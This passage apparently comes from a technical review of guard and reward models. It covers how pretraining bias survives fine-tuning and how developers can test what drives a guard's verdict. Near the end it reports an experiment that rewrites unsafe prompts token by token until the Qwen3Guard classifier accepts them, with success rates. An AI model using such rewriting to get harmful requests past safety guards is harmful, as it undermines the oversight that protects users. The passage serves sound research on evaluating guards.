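Developers can reduce such gaps without changing the backbone. Baldini and colleagues adjusted the scores of a finished BERT classifier with a method that limits the differences between groups. On Jigsaw, this lowered the measure from 0.18 to 0.08 for religion and from 0.10 to 0.05 for gender, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for race. It stayed at 0.15 for comments that mention LGBT people.

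### What fine-tuning overwrites

Earlier research on encoders examined whether bias in a pretrained model predicts bias in the classifier built on it. If it does, developers could test or correct the pretrained model once instead of checking every classifier. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) studied word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word the same vector in every context, and found that bias in the vectors correlated with bias in the finished application only in a few narrow settings.

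Steed, Panda and colleagues tested the idea in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) on RoBERTa, an encoder with a classification head. One task was to guess a person's occupation from an online biography, and the other was to recognize toxic comments by Wikipedia editors. Before fine-tuning, the researchers changed the encoder by adding noise to its word vectors, removing directions associated with gender, or replacing all its weights with random ones.

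Correcting the pretrained encoder hardly affected the bias of the finished classifiers. The occupation classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she", however strongly the researchers had corrected the encoder. A classifier with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of bias across the 28 occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. In the toxic comment task, the correlation was 0.64. The fine-tuning data explained more of the bias than the pretrained encoder did in both tasks.

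Pretraining affected a classifier's bias when the fine-tuning data lacked identity terms. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned any of 50 such terms, including "gay" and "Muslim", and trained the toxicity classifier on the rest. The pretrained version kept almost the same pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.93 with the original. Without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

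The two versions had the same design and fine-tuning data and differed only in whether the encoder was pretrained, so this comparison shows directly that a bias can be inherited from pretraining. Deleting sensitive words from the fine-tuning data can therefore fail to remove a bias. However, the version without pretraining still learned the usual bias from the labels when even a few comments contained a term.

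The same explanation fits the reward models. Fine-tuning overwrites what the backbone learned about topics that the training examples cover, and leaves much of the rest in place. Preference data probably contains few examples that compare love with freedom, just as the reduced comment data contained none about gay people.

Adding examples to counter a bias may work better than deleting examples. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tests a related approach, in which developers first fine-tune an encoder on one task with an added objective against bias. They then replace the head and fine-tune the encoder on another task without that objective. According to Steed and colleagues, the first round of fine-tuning can reduce bias in the second task.

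Part of the disagreement over encoders comes from how researchers measured bias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment in which bias in the model had strongly predicted bias in the application when both were measured on the same dataset. With the model's bias measured on a different dataset, the relationship disappeared (r² = 0.025). *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) revisited the 2020 study and matched the words used in the two measurements. The correlations were then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but there was little or no correlation for detecting hate speech, the task closest to a guard's.

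More recent work studies causal models that receive a task as a prompt, without fine-tuning. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, gave four such models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They did this once with the model's ordinary next-word probabilities and once with a multiple-choice prompt. Across occupations, the two measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94, which stayed at or above 0.90 when they changed the examples in the prompt.

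The high correlation is not very surprising, because the weights, sentences and measure were the same both times. It still matters to anyone who uses a general-purpose model as a guard by giving it a written policy, since no training examples correct what the model had already learned. The size of the bias can change even when the correlation is high. With the multiple-choice prompt, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points for Llama 3 70B, but only from 29.5 to 28.2 for Falcon 40B.

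## What can be learned about a decision

When a guard model flags a harmless message such as "Kill the lights", its developers may want to know which words affected the decision, what the network's hidden states represent, or whether the model's stated reason reflects what caused the flag, and each question requires a different experiment.

| Question | Experiment that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which part of the input mattered? | Remove or replace that part and score the text again |
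| What does the model represent internally? | Change the hidden state and see whether the score changes as predicted |
| Did a stated reason cause the verdict? | Keep the input, replace the reason and see whether the verdict changes |

Researchers have run such experiments for only some of the methods below. The others produce explanations that look plausible but may be wrong.

### The last step of a classification head

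Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is high if a message contains violent words, and the second is high if it mentions people. (Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely have such simple meanings.) A head with weights (2, 2) and a bias of −6 then computes

score = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 6

| Message | Hidden state | Score | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
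| Kill the lights | (2, 0) | −2 | 12% |
| Greet the neighbours | (0, 2) | −2 | 12% |
| Kill the neighbours | (2, 2) | 2 | 88% |

The head projects the hidden state onto one direction, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect the score. For example, moving the last hidden state from (2, 2) to (3, 1) leaves the score at 2. A two-class head does the same, using the difference between its two rows as the direction, and so does a single-token text verdict.

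Anyone can calculate how much each number adds to the score in this step, but that does not explain why the first number is 2. The backbone might produce that value for a threat, for slang or for any sentence with the word "kill", and the head cannot distinguish these cases.

Na found that projecting an encoder's output onto a single line separates harmful from harmless texts well. A randomly chosen harmful text scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 92.6% of the time. Training with a linear head should produce this separation. It does not mean that harm is easy to recognize, because the difficult processing happens in the layers below the head.

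Heads with several layers are less transparent, because no single direction determines the score. *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small network to the last hidden states of a chatbot, so that the chatbot's own computation is also used to screen its text. With Llama 3.1 8B as the chatbot, a five-layer head had an F1 about 5 points higher than a single-layer one.

### Scores for single tokens

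ShieldHead scores every token, and its developers show the scores as colours over the text. In one example, it marks "steal" as risky in a user's question but not in the chatbot's answer, where "steal" comes after the words "not permissible to". The head evidently uses context as well as the word itself.

In a causal model, the first high score marks where the evidence became sufficient for a flag, which is not always where the most important word appeared. If the two-number head above scored "Kill the neighbours" token by token, the score would stay low at "Kill" and jump at "neighbours", although both words contribute equally. In "As for the neighbours, kill them", the score would jump at "kill". To find out which word mattered, a developer has to replace the earlier word and score the text again.

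Xuan and colleagues tested ShieldHead's token scores on 30 pairs of prompts and responses, with 2,694 tokens. Two annotators labeled each token, and every token that followed an unsafe one in the same sentence also counted as unsafe. ShieldHead reached an accuracy of 78.0% and an F1 of 84.7. Since 1,745 tokens were unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have an accuracy of 64.8% and an F1 of 78.6. ShieldHead's two figures imply that it flagged about 94% of the unsafe tokens but also about half of the safe ones, so a flagged token is weak evidence that the harm is there.

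ShieldHead's training data had no human labels for individual tokens, so each token started with the label of the whole text. During training, its label moved towards the label of whichever of two reference vectors was closer. The method built these vectors from the tokens that the head classified most confidently. Adding token labels raised average F1 on responses from 80.0 to 81.7 with this adjustment, but lowered it to 79.7 without it.

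The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test of Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 responses. In about 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell in the sentence that annotators had marked. The Qwen team asked annotators to mark sentences because they often disagree about the exact token, and it dropped responses with inconsistent annotations. The 86% therefore applies to fairly clear cases and does not show that the guard finds the right word. By a looser measure, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in 66.8% of another 569 responses, which included visible reasoning.

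A classifier can flag the right sentence for the wrong reason. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 flagged text a median of 40 tokens before the harm began, because it relied heavily on the prompt. The location tests for ShieldHead and Qwen3Guard-Stream do not change any words in the text, so they measure agreement with annotators rather than what caused the score.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

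ShieldHead is a probe, a head trained on the hidden states of a frozen chatbot. Xuan and colleagues trained one version only on labels for whole texts, and it had an average F1 of 76.7 on prompts, compared with 74.1 for Llama Guard 3. The hidden states must therefore contain information about harm.

A chatbot doesn't necessarily use the information a probe finds in it, for example when it refuses a request. A probe can also pick up something simpler than its label suggests. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the probes for malicious requests failed once the most predictive words were removed.

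Sparse autoencoders don't need a label to start with. They rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of many possible features, of which only a few are active at once:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_M f_M

Each f is a fixed direction, and each a measures how active that feature is. M is much larger than the number of entries in x, but most of the a's are zero. Researchers examine the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "insults". If a linear head with weights w scores the hidden state, the score splits up in the same way:

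w·x ≈ a₁(w·f₁) + a₂(w·f₂) + … + a_M(w·f_M)

Suppose a reward model has a "polite refusal" feature that adds 0.5 per unit of activity and an "insult" feature that subtracts 1. A response with activities of 3 and 2 gets a reward of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Setting the weight of the insult feature to zero would raise the reward to 1.5.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model called SARM on this principle. SARM outperformed conventional reward models on a range of alignment tasks, and adjusting the weights of individual features changed its preferences. This adjustment intervenes on the model's internals, but the formula guarantees that changing a weight changes the reward whenever the feature is active, so the experiment does not show that researchers named the features correctly. They would have to check the names on new texts.

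*SAFER* (2025) extracts features from an ordinary reward model, keeps those rated most relevant to safety, and uses them to corrupt or clean the preference data. This can show that the features identify influential training examples, but it does not directly test whether the features cause a particular score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that change when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning. It then reduces their effect when the reward model is used, without retraining it.

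*NExT-Guard* (2026) monitors a response as it is generated, using features from Qwen3Guard-Gen, which normally classifies complete texts. The method needs no token labels. It shows that the features contain useful information about harm, but not that the guard's own verdict depends on them. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Marks and colleagues traced groups of such features and used them to reduce bias in a classifier for gender and profession. This comes closer to showing that the features affect the verdict, because intervening on them changed the classifier's behaviour.

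### Reasons that a guard writes

A text verdict can come with readable reasons, but only reasons written before the verdict can have affected it. Llama Guard writes its category code after the verdict. The code may still be informative, because the hidden state that produced the verdict may already represent the category. A rationale written before the verdict may not have affected it either, so its effect has to be tested.

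Na concludes from two tests that when a guard reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict is settled before the guard writes its reasons. In the first test, Na resampled the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, which changed only 5.08% of verdicts. In the second, Na trained a probe on the hidden state just before the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both early and late in the reasoning.

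Neither test proves this. A guard whose verdict depended on sound reasoning would also give the same answer each time. The probe's average could stay flat while individual scores rose and fell, and the probe reads the hidden states without changing them. A better test would keep the prompt and substitute reasoning that argues for the opposite label.

ARBITER gives more direct evidence that a guard's reasons don't always match its verdicts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes this guard, built on Llama 3.1 8B. ARBITER writes the best case for calling a prompt safe, then the best case for calling it unsafe, and compares the two. It then names a winner and gives a final label. If the prompt is unsafe, it also quotes the exact phrases that make it so.

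Two annotators read ARBITER's reasoning for 200 prompts, half of them unsafe. The comparison supported the final label in only about 85% of cases, although the winner matched the final label in 99.5%. The comparison reached the correct label in about 80% of cases. ARBITER's published error rates imply that its final labels would be correct in about 86% of such a sample, so the labels seem more reliable than the comparisons.

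The training probably explains the mismatch. The winner and the final label come from the dataset, while the model wrote its own example reasoning before fine-tuning. The loss also weights errors in the reasoning a tenth as much as errors in the label. Some of the comparisons may also have ended without choosing a side. The 85% agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the verdict, since both could follow directly from the prompt.

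Islam and colleagues tested the cited phrases by deleting them from unsafe prompts that ARBITER had classified correctly, then running ARBITER again. The table gives the average probability of "unsafe" for three versions of ARBITER, each tested on the dataset it was trained on.

| Dataset | Full prompt | First phrase deleted | All phrases deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
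| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The cited phrases clearly affect the guard's decision, but the experiment does not compare deleting them with deleting an equal number of other words. On WildGuardMix, the guard still gives "unsafe" more than half the probability after all the cited phrases are deleted, so it may be using evidence that it did not list. The experiment also tests only the phrases, not whether the preceding argument is faithful.

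*ConsisGuard* (2026) argues for checking separately whether a reasoning guard's rationale follows the written policy and whether its verdict follows the rationale. A rationale can also get the facts wrong. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied guards for images and text. Some rationales described things that were not in the image, and others described the image correctly but misjudged whether it was dangerous. Both errors were widespread, and neither higher accuracy nor a larger model reliably reduced them, so a guard can give the right verdict for false reasons.

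*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, which ARBITER's developers also built to provide explanations without writing them every time. LR-Guard compresses a teacher model's reasoning into internal vectors and turns them back into text on request. It runs 19.4 times as fast as its teacher on single prompts. The reconstructed text closely resembles the teacher's reasoning, but that is not evidence that it explains LR-Guard's own verdict. Researchers could test this by changing the internal vectors and checking whether the verdict and the explanation change together.

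### Whether reasoning improves accuracy

Writing a rationale might improve the verdict even if the rationale does not explain it. Na trained the same models on the same examples with and without reasoning, with three runs for each version. The scores are average F1 over three kinds of task.

| Model | With reasoning | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24 billion parameters | 81.35 | 81.42 |
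| T5, 220 million parameters | 72.97 | 80.02 |

Reasoning made no difference to the Llama model and hurt T5, an older model that combines an encoder with a text generator. Na suggests that reasoning may still help with policies that require several steps, which these benchmarks hardly test.

ARBITER's results look more favourable to reasoning at first. Islam and colleagues trained on each of three datasets and tested on all three, which gives nine F1 scores for each method. These are the averages:

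| Training target | Ordinary loss | Loss weighted by part of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 78.3 | Not tested |
| Simple reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Cases for both labels | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the ordinary loss, the version without reasoning did best. That loss averages over all tokens, so long reasoning leaves the label with little influence on training. The weighted loss averages each part of the answer separately, and with it both reasoning versions slightly surpassed the one without reasoning. But there is no result for the version without reasoning trained with the weighted loss. It might benefit too, since it also writes a label, phrases and formatting, so the gain of 1.6 points can't be credited to reasoning.

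*Safety Through Reasoning* also holds the backbone and training data fixed, and takes its example reasoning from the much larger model DeepSeek-R1. According to Islam and colleagues, it found that reasoning improved generalization and made better use of limited training data, but slowed answers. Unrestricted reasoning added about 171% to the response time, and limiting it to one sentence reduced the increase to about 35%. ARBITER takes 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a version that doesn't reason.

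### Finding the important words

An encoder with a classification head outputs no explanation, so developers usually rely on attribution methods, which assign each word a share of the score. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and measures the change in score. LIME deletes random sets of words, scores each shortened text and fits a weighted sum to the results. SHAP averages the effect of adding a word over the possible combinations of the other words. These methods need only the scores, so they work with any of the three designs.

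Deleting single words and SHAP can give different answers for the same text. In the two-number example, the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.2% with neither "Kill" nor "neighbours", 12% with either one and 88% with both. Deleting either word lowers the probability by 76 percentage points, so the two effects add up to 152 points, more than the total rise of 88. SHAP gives each word 44 points, which add up to that total. Deleting single words can also miss important ones. If a text contains two threats and either would be enough for a flag, deleting one changes almost nothing, so neither appears important.

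Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, warn that LIME and SHAP can misrepresent how a classifier reached its decision because they produce their explanations afterwards. Their guard, LEG, is an encoder of up to 304 million parameters with two heads, one that classifies the prompt and one that marks the words that explain the label. The second head can mark "kill" as unsafe in "How to kill someone?" and as safe in "How to kill a computer process?". A causal model's score at "kill" would be the same in both prompts, because the model has not yet read the words that follow.

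Islam and Surdeanu got the word labels by asking GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. They used its answers only if it rejected the false assumption, and kept the words that appeared in both. LEG therefore learns to mark the words that GPT-4o-mini would choose, which may not be the words that influenced LEG's own label. The two heads share an encoder, but the loss does not require them to use the same evidence.

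Islam and Surdeanu report that LEG's explanations were faithful in a separate evaluation. Agreement with the generated word labels, which is a different measure, varies widely. In ARBITER's comparison, the largest LEG had an F1 of 79.6 on the words in Aegis 2.0 after training on that dataset, but 38.1 on WildGuardMix after training on ToxicChat.

LEG's loss could also encourage shortcuts, because it adds weight to a mistake on a word when the correct label is the one the word usually has. It therefore adds weight when a model fails to mark "kill" in a threat, but not when the model wrongly marks it in a question about computers.

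### Attention weights and word likelihoods

Attention weights are another popular way to find important words, but researchers disagree about whether they explain anything. Each weight sets how much the vector from one position contributes to the next layer. If two positions have the same vector, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 changes nothing, so a high weight does not prove that a word mattered. After a few layers, the vector at a position also contains information from other words. When the vectors differ, the weights do affect the result, so they can be a useful clue.

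*Safety Reconstructed* offers some evidence for both views. Its LLaDA-Guard, which scores a text by how much better "unsafe" explains its words than "safe" does, can hide one token at a time and recalculate the score:

importance of token i = score of the full text − score with token i hidden

A token with a high value makes the text look more unsafe. To rewrite unsafe prompts, LLaDA-Guard hid the tokens that were most important by these values and filled the gaps as if the prompt were safe. It repeated this until the largest Qwen3Guard accepted the result or the number of replacements reached its limit. For comparison, tokens were also chosen by the attention weights of LLaDA-Guard and other guards. The table gives the share of prompts that Qwen3Guard accepted.

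| How the tokens were chosen | Lowest limit | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, hiding each token | 37.6% | 60.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard, attention | 21.3% | 53.0% |
| WildGuard, attention | 14.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, attention | 14.1% | 48.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion, attention | 12.2% | 40.9% |

Hiding tokens worked better than attention on the same model, especially when few replacements were allowed. But attention was of some use, since the results depended on which model's attention weights the experiment used. The experiment did not include a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, which would show how much attention helps. It also did not try hiding tokens with the other guards, so the advantage may come from hiding tokens and not from LLaDA-Guard's way of scoring.

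The figure of 60.7% is doubtful. The paper's separate results for the highest limit are 99.0% on XSTest, 55.0% on ToxicChat and 17.0% on OpenAI's moderation data, which average 57.0%. Using that average would reduce the lead over LLaDA-Guard's attention from 7.7 points to 4.0. XSTest also raises every method's average, because even the worst method succeeded on 77% of XSTest prompts.

The experiment changes the input, so it can show that the chosen words affect the verdict of another guard, Qwen3Guard. But Qwen3Guard, too, can react to single words, so it may accept a rewritten prompt that is still unsafe. The rewritten prompt may also ask for something different. In one example, LLaDA-Guard turned "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" into a request to describe the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe". Human readers would have to judge whether the new prompts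 are harmless and still useful.
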